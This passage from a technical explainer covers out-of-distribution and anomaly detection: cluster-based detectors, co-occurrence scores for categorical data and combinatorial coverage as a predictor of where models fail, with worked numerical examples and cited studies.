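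No threshold or robust estimator can correct this. If the user knows the form of the relation, they can replace y with y − x², which turns the unfamiliar combination into an extreme value of a single feature. Otherwise, nearest-neighbour distance is the better choice because it can follow data of any shape, given enough reference points.

Separate groups cause the same failure. For example, a dataset might consist of four equally large groups centred on (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), each with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both features. Values near 0 are the most common for each feature and make up half of the data. Yet no reference point has both values near 0, and the point (0, 0) lies ten standard deviations from the centre of every group. It is also the mean of the whole dataset, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0. A detector that measured the distance from the centre of the nearest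 group, using that group's own covariance, would give a squared distance of 100, but it would first have to find the groups.

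## What does clustering the training data add?

Clustering divides the reference data into groups of similar points, so that a detector can compare a new input with the nearest group instead of with the mean of all the data. A variant of the previous section's last example has four equally large clusters centred on (0, 5), (10, 5), (5, 0) and (5, 10), each with a standard deviation of 1 in both features. The unfamiliar combination is now (5, 5), where the dependence ratio is 0.000015, so the combination is about 67,000 times rarer than it would be if the features were independent.

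A single ellipse fitted to all the data again gives this point, (5, 5), a Mahalanobis distance of 0. Each feature has an overall variance of 13.5, of which 12.5 comes from the gaps between the clusters and 1 from the spread inside them. The centre of a real cluster therefore has a squared distance of 25/13.5 ≈ 1.9, which makes it look less familiar than the empty space in the middle. But (5, 5) is five standard deviations from the centre of every cluster, and only about four in a million members of a cluster lie that far out.

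### From clusters to a score

K-means is the simplest way to find the clusters. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts from k initial centres. It assigns each reference point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The detector keeps only the final centres and scores a new input by its distance to the nearest one.

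Clustering takes much less computation than searching for neighbours. *SHRUG-FM* (2025), which estimates how reliable a model's output is on satellite images, uses k-means for that reason. It describes a comparison with the nearest neighbours in the pretraining data as the ideal, but cluster centres are easier to store and share. Goldstein and Uchida (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data*, timed both approaches on 620,000 records of network traffic. The neighbour search took about nine hours on a single processor thread. A detector with ten clusters took five minutes, including ten runs of k-means to get a stable result.

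A Gaussian mixture gives each cluster a shape and a weight as well as a centre. It describes the data as a sum of k normal distributions:

p(x) = π₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + πₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here πⱼ is the share of the data in cluster j, and μⱼ and Σⱼ are the cluster's centre and covariance matrix. Like k-means, the fitting procedure alternates between assigning points to clusters and updating the clusters. It computes the probability that each point came from each cluster, then uses these probabilities to re-estimate the shares, centres and covariances. The score of a new input x is −log p(x), which is high where the density is low.

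A third detector uses the covariance matrices but not the weights. It computes the squared Mahalanobis distance from the input to each cluster's centre, using that cluster's covariance, and keeps the smallest distance. Goldstein and Uchida describe a version called CMGOS that divides this distance by a chi-squared cutoff, so that inputs scoring 1 or less are probably normal.

If each method finds the four clusters correctly, all three flag (5, 5) by a wide margin:

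| Detector | Score of (5, 5) | 99 percent of familiar points score below |
|---|---|---|
| Single ellipse, squared distance | 0 | 4.1 |
| Distance to nearest k-means centre | 5 | 3.0 |
| Gaussian mixture, −log p(x) | 14.3 | 7.8 |
| Squared distance to nearest cluster, own covariance | 25 | 9.2 |

The cluster-based local outlier factor (CBLOF) also takes cluster size into account. It sorts the clusters by size and divides them into large and small ones. A point's score is its distance to the centre of its own cluster if that cluster is large, or to the centre of the nearest large cluster if it is small. A small, tight group of faulty records therefore doesn't count as familiar just because the records resemble one another. CBLOF assigns a new input to its nearest cluster and scores it by the same rule.

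The original CBLOF multiplies each score by the number of points in the cluster, which is meant to correct for density. An outlier beside a cluster of 10 points then gets a fiftieth of the score of an equally distant point beside a cluster of 500. On a breast cancer dataset, Goldstein and Uchida measured an average AUROC of 0.30 with the multiplication and 0.95 without it. PyOD, a library of outlier detectors, turns the multiplication off by default (Zhao and Huang, *Source code for pyod.models.cblof*).

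Their code divides the clusters into large and small. It first looks for a division where the large clusters hold at least 90 percent of the data and the next cluster is at least five times smaller. If there is none, it accepts a division that meets either condition. With the four equal clusters and k = 4, no division meets either condition, and the code stops with an error. With ten or more clusters, a valid division always exists. However, the code never tries classing every cluster as large, so it always treats at least one as small, even when all the reference data are sound.

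### Density-based clusters and new points

DBSCAN finds clusters without using centres. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of points. A reference point with at least that many points within the radius is a core point, and core points within the radius of one another belong to the same cluster. Other points within the radius of a core point join its cluster, and DBSCAN labels the rest "noise".

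Plain DBSCAN labels only the data it clustered and has no rule for a new point. Adding the point and rerunning the algorithm could change the existing clusters, because one more point can turn a neighbour into a core point and join two clusters. Software packages therefore add their own rule. According to RDocumentation's *predict*, the R package dbscan gives a new point the label of a clustered point within the radius, or labels it noise if there is none. This amounts to a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and the noise points removed from its reference set. With 1,000 reference points in the four clusters, the one nearest to (5, 5) is typically about 2 away, so a radius of 0.5 makes (5, 5) noise.

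HDBSCAN is a later algorithm that looks for clusters at many densities instead of using one radius. It can find clusters of any shape, whereas k-means assumes they are convex, according to IBM's software documentation. HDBSCAN has the same difficulty with new points. hdbscan's *Predicting clusters for new points* explains that new data should be able to create, split or merge clusters, but that labels from different runs could then not be compared. The library instead offers a function that keeps the clusters fixed and finds where a new point would fall among them. In the guide's demonstration, the function labels 35 of 50 randomly placed points as noise.

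This function never creates a cluster. If a hundred similar inputs arrive from an empty region, it labels them all as noise, and only rerunning HDBSCAN could show that they belong together. hdbscan's *Frequently Asked Questions* also warns that performance can fall considerably beyond about 50 to 100 features.

### The number and shape of the clusters

The benefit of clustering disappears if the number of clusters is too small. With k = 2, k-means joins the four clusters into two pairs, with centres at (2.5, 2.5) and (7.5, 7.5). The point (5, 5) is 3.5 from both centres, and the centre of each real cluster is 3.5 from its nearest one, so they all get the same score. With k = 3, one pair remains joined and (5, 5) still scores 3.5, as does about half of the familiar data.

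Too many clusters cause a different problem. If the reference set contains a stray record at (5, 5), k-means with many centres may give that record its own centre, and a later input at (5, 5) will score 0. Even with the right k, unlucky starting positions can leave two centres in one cluster and a third halfway between two others. Running the algorithm several times helps with this, but not with a poor choice of k. Goldstein and Uchida varied the number of clusters from 10 to 50, and did the same with the number of neighbours for neighbour methods. On one dataset of handwritten digits, the AUROC of unweighted CBLOF had a standard deviation of 0.051 across these settings, compared with 0.006 for average neighbour distance.

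*SHRUG-FM* chooses k by the elbow method, which plots how closely the clusters fit the data for each k and picks the point after which adding clusters improves the fit only slightly. For mixtures, a common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores the fit and subtracts a penalty for each extra parameter. Both methods favor an economical description of the reference data, which may not be the one that best separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, so it's worth checking several values of k on held-out familiar data and on some artificial unfamiliar combinations.

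K-means also works poorly for elongated clusters because it measures ordinary distance from the centre, which ignores correlation. Using a separate covariance matrix for each cluster solves this but worsens any shortage of reference points, because the detector has to estimate each matrix from one cluster's points alone.

One remedy is to pool the data and give every cluster the same covariance matrix. *ReMaD* (2026), which adapts pretrained networks to new classification tasks, builds on a detector of this kind and points out that it can fit ellipsoidal clusters, whereas ordinary distance assumes spherical ones. Pooling works if the clusters have roughly the same shape. If one cluster has a correlation of 0.9 and another of the same size has −0.9, the pooled correlation is 0, and the detector treats both clusters as round. A variant of CMGOS instead uses a weighted average of the cluster's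 own covariance matrix and the matrix for all the data.

A single ellipse cannot adequately describe a curved relation, such as the earlier example in which y is close to x². Several small clusters can each cover part of the curve, or DBSCAN can follow the whole curve as one cluster if the reference points are dense enough.

### Small groups and repeated errors

A detector can flag members of a legitimate group as unfamiliar because the group is small. Suppose we add a fifth cluster of the same shape, far from the others, that holds 1 percent of the data. In a Gaussian mixture, the density at its centre is about 25 times lower than at the centre of a large cluster because its weight is lower. A threshold that flags 1 percent of all familiar inputs will flag about 20 percent of this group and 0.8 percent of the rest. The overall false positive rate does not show this difference.

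CBLOF would give the group's members even higher outlier scores, since it would classify the group as a small cluster and measure each member's distance from the nearest large cluster. HDBSCAN can label a whole group as noise if it has fewer members than the minimum cluster size, which is 15 in the library's demonstration.

A separate threshold for each cluster can correct the imbalance. *Cluster Paths* (2025), a method for tracing how inputs pass through an image classifier, fits a Gaussian mixture to summaries of the network's internal values and uses the scores of familiar data to set a minimum likelihood for each cluster. In the example, flagging the most distant 1 percent of each cluster would give the small group the same false positive rate as the others. The threshold is unreliable for a very small cluster, though, because twelve points give almost no information about where the outer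 1 percent begins.

The same correction makes repeated errors look familiar. If a fault in the reference data has produced 40 similar records, k-means or a mixture may give them their own cluster, and a separate threshold for that cluster would accept further cases of the fault. CBLOF is designed to avoid this, but it treats small clusters in general as suspect. Cluster size doesn't show whether 40 records are a rare breed of dog or a faulty import, so someone has to look at a few records from each small cluster and decide whether the cluster belongs in the reference set.

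Tests on clustered anomalies may not show how well a detector finds unfamiliar combinations of feature values. *ADBench* creates clustered anomalies by multiplying the mean of each feature by five, which can put individual features outside their normal range. A cluster of faulty combinations made of ordinary values would be harder to find.

Scattered errors can also cause harm by producing a cluster so wide that it covers empty space. Suppose 4 percent of the reference records in the four-cluster example are errors, spread around (5, 5) with a standard deviation of 5, and the mixture has a fifth component that fits them. The score of (5, 5) drops from 14.3 to 8.3, and the threshold that 99 percent of the reference data stay below rises from 7.8 to more than 9, so the detector now accepts the point. If the wide component is left out of the score, the detector flags the point again. A user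 can find such components by looking for low weights combined with large variances. A ring-shaped cluster needs a different remedy, because its centre is empty even if all the data are sound. It can be split into several clusters, so that none is centred on the empty middle.

### Clusters inside neural networks

Researchers have applied these detectors to the embeddings of neural networks, which often place similar inputs close together. In *Is it all a cluster game?* (2022), Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues tested how much the clusters matter. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The detectors had to distinguish familiar test images from images in the other collection or from photographs of house numbers. The researchers compared clusters based on class labels with clusters found by k-means or a Gaussian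 mixture. They also compared three training methods, different numbers of clusters, and two distance measures.

For a network trained to pull images of the same class together, ten k-means clusters closely matched the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with about 90 percent of the images in a cluster belonging to one class. The radius that held 95 percent of a cluster's images was almost 2.5 times as large for the largest cluster as for the smallest. In ten dimensions, a sphere with 2.5 times the radius has about 9,500 times the volume, so a single threshold for all the clusters might accept a lot of empty space around the small ones.

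A single threshold did slightly better than separate ones in most cases. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues suggest that one threshold was enough because the clusters overlapped. When they trained a network without class labels, the classes overlapped heavily, and treating all the data as one cluster with a Mahalanobis distance worked best. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary classifier with one cluster per class and a distance based on the angle between embeddings did best. They found no method that was clearly best overall. The unfamiliar images came from other collections, so the experiments didn't test unfamiliar combinations directly.

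Later studies report some gains from clustering, though with different methods and data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression* (2024) lets a text belong partly to several clusters. On embeddings from a pretrained model, its AUROC was 4 points higher than that of the best alternative, a nearest-neighbour detector. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines clusters with nearest-neighbour scoring on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Performance improved as clusters were added but levelled off at seven, so a useful number of clusters can be far smaller than the number of classes. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) applies k-means to an image model's internal features to find unfamiliar objects, and lists fixing the number of clusters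 in advance as a possible limitation.

*GEM* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that operate phones and computers. Each input pairs a screenshot with a user's instruction. The pair can be unfamiliar even if both parts are ordinary, for example when the user asks for a function that the app on the screen doesn't have. The detector computes the mean of the training embeddings and measures each training pair's distance from it. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to these distances, using BIC to choose the number of components. The detector accepts a new pair if its distance from the mean is within a set number of standard deviations of any component's centre.

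Across eight datasets, the detector's accuracy averaged 23.7 percentage points higher than the best alternative's on each dataset, and it made no errors on five of them. The results depended heavily on the underlying model. On phones, accuracy was above 93 percent with several models but only 33 percent with OS-Atlas and 29 percent with LLaVA 1.5.

Part of the reason may be that this method measures only the distance from the mean and ignores the direction. In the four-cluster example, familiar points lie about 5 from the mean, so the method would correctly flag (5, 5), which is at the mean. But it would accept (8.5, 8.5), which is also about 5 from the mean but 3.8 standard deviations from the nearest cluster centre.

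### Clustering the flagged inputs

Clustering the records that a detector has flagged can also show whether many of them are alike, which a list of scores doesn't show. Suppose the detector flags 60 records in a month. If they have little in common, they may be the usual false positives and typing errors. If 40 of them describe pregnant male dogs registered by the same clinic, the clinic's software probably has a fault.

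Several algorithms for streaming data automatically check whether unfamiliar inputs form a new group. *Classification under Streaming Emerging New Classes* (2016) describes ECSMiner, which buffers inputs that fall outside every known k-means cluster, then tests whether they form a new class. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes an earlier algorithm, OLINDDA, which periodically clusters its buffered inputs and either merges each group with a similar known one or adds it as new.

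The system needs a rule for deciding which groups are real. *A Robust Framework for Classifying Evolving Document Streams in an Expert-Machine-Crowd Setting* (2016) looks for groups whose members are close to one another and far from every existing category. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) lets the system accept a group as a discovery, return it to the buffer to wait for more data, or ignore it. Waiting gives more reliable groups but delays the response, which is a serious problem if the model is already acting on the inputs. Rare new classes remain difficult, and *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026), which still uses ECSMiner as a baseline, singles out streams in which as few as 5 percent of the inputs are new.

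Particle physicists are usually looking for a pattern across many collisions, not for one strange collision. Hajer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Novelty Detection Meets Collider Physics*, therefore contrast two kinds of score. An isolation-based score measures how far an event lies from the reference data, as the detectors above do. A clustering-based score measures whether the new data contain more events around that point than the reference data predict:

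score ∝ (observed − expected) / √expected

If the reference data predict 100 events in a small region and the new data contain 150, the excess of 50 is five times the typical chance variation of 10. Hajer and colleagues estimate the density around an event in each dataset from the distances to its nearest neighbours in that dataset.

In one simulation, a narrow cluster of 10,000 new events lay inside the region occupied by 10,000 ordinary ones. The isolation-based score missed the cluster because each event looked familiar, while the clustering-based score detected it. However, chance concentrations of ordinary events can also raise a clustering-based score, and examining more regions turns up more of them. Multiplying the two scores and taking the square root suppresses many of these false alarms, since they mostly occur where the reference data are dense and the isolation-based score is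 low. In a second simulation, with one new event for every 20 ordinary ones, the combined score improved sensitivity by about 50 percent over either score alone.

*Detecting New Physics as Novelty* (Jiang, Juste and colleagues, 2022) varied the position and width of a cluster of 1,000 new events hidden among 100,000 ordinary ones. The isolation-based score depended mainly on how far the cluster was from the centre of the ordinary data, and the clustering-based score on how narrow the cluster was. A wide cluster at a moderate distance was the hardest to detect.

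The isolation-based score is the relevant one for a model that has to answer one input at a time, because a single unfamiliar combination produces no measurable excess for a clustering-based score to detect. A clustering-based score can also rise when a familiar combination becomes more common. That change may matter to the people running the system, but it doesn't mean the model lacks training data for the combination.

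A group of points can be strong evidence of an anomaly even when none of them crosses the detector's threshold alone. *Detecting Clusters of Anomalies on Low-Dimensional Feature Subsets* (Qiu, Miller and Kesidis, 2015) searches network traffic for groups of connections that are all slightly unusual on the same few features. A group's score is the product of its connections' p-values, multiplied by the number of ways to choose that many connections and features to correct for the size of the search. In a batch of 100 connections with 20 features each, one connection with a p-value of 0.01 on some pair of features is unremarkable. If 20 connections have that p-value on the same pair, the corrected score is 190 × (5.4 × 10²⁰) × 10⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷.

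The method uses Gaussian mixtures for pairs of features, so it would give (5, 5) in the four-cluster example a very low p-value. Within a single cluster, it can miss unfamiliar combinations because its p-value depends on how far each feature lies from the cluster's centre but not on the direction. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, it would give (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) the same p-value. A p-value based on the Mahalanobis distance from the cluster's centre would distinguish them.

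## How are unusual combinations of categories found?

The detectors in the last two sections rely on distances, but categories such as breeds or occupations have no natural distance between them. If we number the breeds of dog from 1 to 200, breed 7 is closer to breed 8 than to breed 90 only because of the arbitrary numbering. A common substitute is to count the features on which two records differ, but this treats all differences alike. A pregnant male dog may differ from a pregnant female on only one feature, and an ordinary dog whose exact combination of breed, colour and age is new to the register may also differ from a recorded dog on only one.

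Coding each category as 0 or 1 allows a Mahalanobis distance to be computed, but the distance mostly reflects how rare each value is on its own. In the register from the first section, half the dogs are male, 3 percent are pregnant, and none are both. A pregnant male has a squared distance of 36.5 from the mean, and a pregnant female has 32.3. Both figures are high because pregnancy is rare, and ordinary variation in a few other features could easily hide the difference.

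### Low probability mostly picks out rare values

Detectors for categories usually work with counts. Das and Schneider (2007), in *Detecting Anomalous Records in Categorical Data Sets*, describe the standard method as estimating the joint probability of a record's values, usually with a Bayesian network, and flagging the least probable records. The network builds the joint distribution from the features that depend directly on one another. Das and Schneider object that this method often flags a record just because it contains a rare value.

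*Beauty and Brains* (Bertens, Vreeken and Siebes, 2015) shows the difference with a dataset in which almost everyone drinks either Coke or Pepsi, but hardly anyone drinks both. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people drink Coke, 500 drink Pepsi and 5 drink both. Another 4 people drink birch beer, and 2 of them also drink Coke.

The joint probability of Coke and Pepsi is 0.005, and that of Coke and birch beer is 0.002. A detector that ranks combinations by probability therefore treats Coke and birch beer as the more unusual pair. But half of birch beer drinkers drink Coke, the same proportion as among all people, so the combination is not unusual, and its probability is low only because birch beer is rare.

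### Comparing a combination with its parts

Das and Schneider's answer is to compare the probability of a combination with the marginal probabilities of its parts. If a record has the values a on one set of features and b on another set that doesn't overlap with it, the comparison is

r(a, b) = P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))

When each set has one feature, this is the dependence ratio from the first section. It is 0.005/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.02 for Coke and Pepsi, and 1 for Coke and birch beer.

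Larger sets of values can reveal unusual combinations that don't show up in pairs. The first section described three features that are each high or low, where the data contain only the combinations with no highs or two highs. In those data, every pair of values has a ratio of 1. If a new record has three highs, we can treat the first two as a single value and calculate its ratio with the third. A quarter of the data have highs on the first two features and half have a high on the third, so independence predicts that an eighth of the data have all three. None do, so the ratio is 0.

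The number of comparisons rises quickly with the size of the sets. A record with 20 features has 190 pairs of single features to compare. If each set may contain one or two features, there are 18,145 comparisons.

A search can save time by skipping sets of features that are nearly independent in the reference data. Mutual information, the average of log₂ r over the data, measures how much can be learned about one set from the other. For Coke and Pepsi it is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1. For sex and pregnancy it is only 0.03 bits, even though no male is pregnant, because so few dogs are pregnant. A search that skipped everything below 0.1 bits would miss every pregnant male, so the cutoff has to be low to catch unusual combinations that involve uncommon values.

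Das and Schneider report that comparing with marginals worked better on real datasets and on real data with artificial anomalies. They study outlier detection, where the training data are unlabelled and already contain a small percentage of anomalous records. If one fault accounts for many of those records, the combinations it produces will have a higher ratio and be harder to find.

### The co-occurrence score

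Bertens and colleagues turn the comparison into a score for a whole record. They look for patterns, which are sets of values that often occur together, and compare every pair of patterns X and Y that the record contains:

score = largest value of log₂ [ P(X) · P(Y) / P(XY) ]

P(XY) is the share of records that contain both patterns. For two single values, the quantity inside the brackets is 1 divided by the dependence ratio. Each additional bit means the combination is half as frequent relative to independence. In the cola example, 250 people would drink both if the choices were independent, but only 5 do. The combination is 50 times rarer than expected, so the score is log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. The score for birch beer with Coke is log₂ 1 = 0.

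Taking the largest value keeps one strange pair from being hidden by many ordinary ones. It also lets the method explain the score by showing the user which pair produced it. Bertens and colleagues recommend running the method alongside two other detectors, one that scores records for unusual length and one that scores them for containing few of the dataset's common patterns.

Searching all patterns is impractical. The most important combinations are of patterns that are common separately but almost never occur together, so a search that skips rare combinations would miss them. The number of pairs to check also grows with the square of the number of patterns. Bertens and colleagues therefore use two existing algorithms, KRIMP and SLIM, to select a small set of patterns. The algorithms search for the set that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the patterns and the records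 encoded with them. A pattern that repeats others or fits only noise makes the description longer, so the algorithms leave it out.

In a test on 5,000 artificial records, the detector ranked the planted anomaly first both with SLIM's selection and with a much fuller list of frequent patterns. With the fuller list, its running time grew exponentially with the number of planted patterns. With SLIM's selection, the detector can still miss an anomaly if the selection leaves out one of the two patterns involved.

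The main experiments used data with two planted patterns, each in 20 percent of the records, and exactly one record contained both. The co-occurrence score ranked that record first in every setting, with 10 repetitions of each. *OC³*, a detector that scores records by how badly they compress, gave it an average rank of about 2,400 to 2,800 among 5,000 records, no better than a random order. A record with both patterns compresses well because each pattern is common and has a short code. COMPREX, a similar method for categorical tables, gave it average ranks between about 2,000 and 3,100.

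These planted anomalies were extreme. If the two patterns were independent, they would be expected to occur together in 200 of the 5,000 records, so a single joint occurrence gives a score of 7.6 bits. If each pattern occurred in only 2 percent of the records, the expected number would be two, and a single joint occurrence would be unremarkable. In a further test with varying frequencies, the score detected the anomaly perfectly only when the patterns were common enough.

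On real data, the results include both errors and genuine exceptions:

| Data | Highly ranked record |
|---|---|
| Census records of 48,842 people | A woman recorded as a husband, then three men recorded as wives |
| 101 animals | The platypus, the only mammal in the data that lays eggs |
| Mammals in 2,183 areas of Europe | The one area where the beech marten's range meets that of the moose |
| 859 abstracts from a data-mining conference | "Pattern mining" with "training", which here meant physical exercise |

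Bertens and colleagues say that the compression detectors miss such records. *OC³* nevertheless ranked three of the four census records between 89th and 148th, in the top 0.3 percent. It ranked the other 4,090th. Nobody knows how many strange combinations these datasets contain, so the detector's recall is unknown.

Bertens and colleagues set the threshold using Cantelli's inequality, which guarantees that, for any distribution, at most 1/(1 + k²) of the scores lie k or more standard deviations above the mean. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean of the familiar scores therefore keeps the false positive rate at or below 10 percent. Among the 101 animals, only the platypus scored above this threshold. The scorpion, the only toothless animal that doesn't lay eggs, scored just below it. Guaranteeing a false positive rate of at most 1 percent would require a threshold about ten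 standard deviations above the mean.

### Combinations that are missing by chance

Bertens and colleagues only score records from their own dataset, so every combination in those records occurs at least once. A new input may contain a combination that never occurs in the reference set. P(XY) is then 0 and the score is infinite, whether the expected number of cases under independence is 250 or 0.2.

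Such gaps are normal. Suppose a table has 20 features with 10 values each. Its 190 pairs of features have 100 pairs of values each, or 19,000 in total, and its 1,140 triples of features have 1.14 million triples of values in total. If the features are independent, all values are equally common and the reference set holds 1,000 records, we expect each pair of values to appear 10 times and only about one of the 19,000 pairs to be missing.

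But we expect to see each triple only once on average, so about 37 percent of them will be missing. A new record contains 1,140 triples, so about 420 of them will be unseen even if the record is ordinary. A detector that flagged every unseen triple would flag almost every record. The problem is worse when some values are rarer than others, because combinations of two or three rare values have much lower expected counts.

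Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) warn in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* that when a dataset has too few observations for the number of possible combinations, some combinations will seem to belong to one class and not another purely by chance.

The detector prevents most of these false alarms by ignoring any combination whose expected count under independence is below a minimum. If the features are independent and the expected count is E, the chance of seeing no cases is about e^(−E). With a minimum of 5, this chance is at most 0.7 percent, but if all 19,000 pairs had an expected count of exactly 5, about 130 of them would still be missing by chance.

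To keep the chance of even one such gap below 1 percent, the expected count must be about 14.5 for every pair and 18.6 for every triple. When each value has a share of 10 percent, this takes 1,450 records for pairs but 18,600 for triples.

Smoothing keeps the uncertain combinations but gives them less weight. A simple version adds 1 to both the expected count E and the observed count O:

smoothed score = log₂ [ (E + 1) / (O + 1) ]

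| Combination | Expected | Observed | Plain score | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coke and Pepsi, 1,000 people | 250 | 5 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Coke and birch beer, 1,000 people | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pregnant and male, 10,000 dogs | 150 | 0 | infinite | 7.2 |
| Two rare values | 0.2 | 0 | infinite | 0.3 |

The added 1 pulls the score towards 0 when there is little evidence, but hardly affects it when the expected count is large. Adding 1 to the observed count alone would also avoid infinite scores, but it would make the two rare values seem to occur together five times as often as expected. With a larger constant, a combination needs more evidence to get a high score. Using 10 instead of 1 lowers the score for the pregnant male from 7.2 to 4.0.

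Neither smoothing nor a minimum expected count can assess a combination when there is too little data. A breed with five dogs in the register gets a low smoothed score when paired with almost any value of another feature, and a minimum expected count excludes it. A low score based on so few records doesn't mean that the combination is familiar, so the expected count is worth reporting along with the score.

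### Combinatorial coverage

Software testers deal with combinations more directly, by listing the ones that are missing. Kuhn and colleagues cite studies in which one or two parameters caused most software failures, and progressively fewer failures involved three or more. Testers can therefore catch many faults by including every pair of settings in at least one test, without trying every complete combination.

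Combinatorial coverage is the share of all possible combinations of a given number of feature values that a dataset contains. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, illustrate it with an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl. They describe each animal by whether it has hair, whether it bears live young, and whether it lives in the ocean or the woods. These three features allow 12 pairs of values, and the four animals cover 10 of them, or 83 percent. The two missing pairs are having hair without bearing live young, and living in the ocean without bearing live young.

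This percentage depends on what counts as possible. A pregnant male dog would be a gap in the coverage of any sound register. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed comparing datasets with each other. Set-difference coverage is the share of the combinations in one dataset that another dataset lacks:

gap = (combinations in the new data but not in the training data) / (combinations in the new data)

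Suppose the four animals are the training data, and the new data are a platypus, counted here as living in the woods, and a sea turtle. Together, the new animals have six different pairs of values. Two of these, hair without live young and ocean without live young, are missing from the training data, although each individual value appears there. The gap is therefore 2/6, or 33 percent.

The list of missing pairs may be more useful than the percentage, because someone who knows the subject can see which are errors, which are impossible and which need more training data. But set-difference coverage gives the same weight to a pair that is missing by chance as to one that would be expected 250 times if the features were independent, so, like the other methods, it needs a minimum expected count.

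### Does coverage predict where models fail?

The best-known test used satellite images of California, which a model had to sort by whether they showed an aircraft. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, by Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, lists 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from the north. A model trained on the southern images lost accuracy on the northern ones, but a model trained on the smaller northern set lost none on the southern images.

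Coverage is a plausible explanation. According to the figures in Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, the northern images contained 98 percent of the combinations in the southern ones, while the southern images contained only 88 percent of those in the northern ones. The northern set was therefore more varied, although it was smaller. This explanation rests on one pair of regions, which may also differ in ways that the chosen features don't describe.

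Lanus and Freeman also describe a follow-up in which researchers retrained a model with a small number of images from the new region. Choosing images that contained missing combinations gave higher accuracy than choosing the same number at random.

A 2022 paper by Cody, Lanus and colleagues, which has the same title as the 2024 work, tested individual images. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region in a map made by an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. An image counted as uncovered if any of its six pairs of feature values was missing from the upright images.

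| Rotation | Uncovered images out of 10,000 | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 375 | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 49% | 18% |

The network did much worse on uncovered images, and the region of the map did not explain this by itself. When Cody and colleagues counted every image in a region as uncovered if the region held any uncovered image, the difference at 45° was much smaller, with accuracies of 55 and 39 percent.

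Still, flagging the uncovered images would have caught only about 7 percent of the errors at 15° and a quarter of those at 45°, because most of the wrongly classified images contained no new pair. When the map was left out of the features, coverage did not correlate with error, because rotating a digit barely changes its darkness or its loops. The digit itself was one of the four features, so in this form the method could not check a new image until somebody had labelled it.

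The results for whole datasets are less encouraging. As the rotation increased from 15° to 90°, accuracy fell from 95 to 17 percent, but the share of combinations that were new stayed between 5 and 10 percent without any clear trend. The share of training combinations missing from the rotated images did rise steadily as accuracy fell, from 4 to 28 percent. However, this measure shows that a batch of inputs is less varied than the training data, not that a particular input contains an unfamiliar combination.

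In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) used the reverse measure on six small tables, including data on wine, rice and breast cancer. In nearly every case, the measure differed between the records a classifier got right and those it got wrong, though the size of the difference depended heavily on the dataset. Some of the difference may come from sample size, because a classifier with 90 percent accuracy gets nine times as many records right as wrong, and a smaller set usually contains fewer of the training combinations. This would also help to explain why the differences tended to grow with accuracy. Transforming the features first, to move the classes further apart, increased the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons and reduced it in 3.

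Irrelevant features produce irrelevant gaps, so it helps to know which combinations affect the model. Lanus and Freeman describe a 2024 experiment that tested for such effects on another set of satellite images of aircraft. For each combination, the researchers trained a new model from scratch on data that excluded it, then compared the model's performance on images with and without that combination. Image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both recall and precision (the share of reported aircraft that were real). Season affected only recall, and the camera's maximum angle from the vertical affected neither. This method is more informative than a coverage figure, but it requires many training runs.

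More recent work has looked at how often each combination appears, since a single example may reveal a software fault but be too little for a model to learn from. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied how unevenly the training data covered combinations and tested several classical learning algorithms on one open dataset. As the imbalance grew, performance rose in some cases and fell in others, and adding more data didn't always help. Standard measures of a feature's importance did not predict the effect. The study was a pilot, but it gives little support for a simple rule such as requiring 20 examples of each combination.

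Another approach compares two sets of data, such as two classes, and lists the combinations that are much more common in one than in the other. Badorf, Durso and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning*, applied it to training and validation data. They also used it to choose which features to keep, with results comparable to principal component analysis, a standard method that replaces the features with a few mixtures of them. A list of combinations is easier to interpret than these mixtures.

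*M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, points out that what full coverage guarantees depends on how the tester defines the features. Suppose there are 4 ways to distort an image and 4 ways to distort the question, each at 3 strengths. If "image version" and "question version" are two features with 12 values each, covering every pair takes 144 tests. If the type and strength of each distortion are separate features, 16 tests can cover every pair of values, but they leave out most combinations of an image version with a question version. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that coverage methods measure the variety of the tests and don't model how combinations affect a system's behaviour.

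### What binning loses

Measurements such as height or temperature have to be divided into bins before a detector can count combinations, and the detector then treats all values in a bin as the same. Cody and Freeman, for example, used k-means to divide each continuous feature into five groups.

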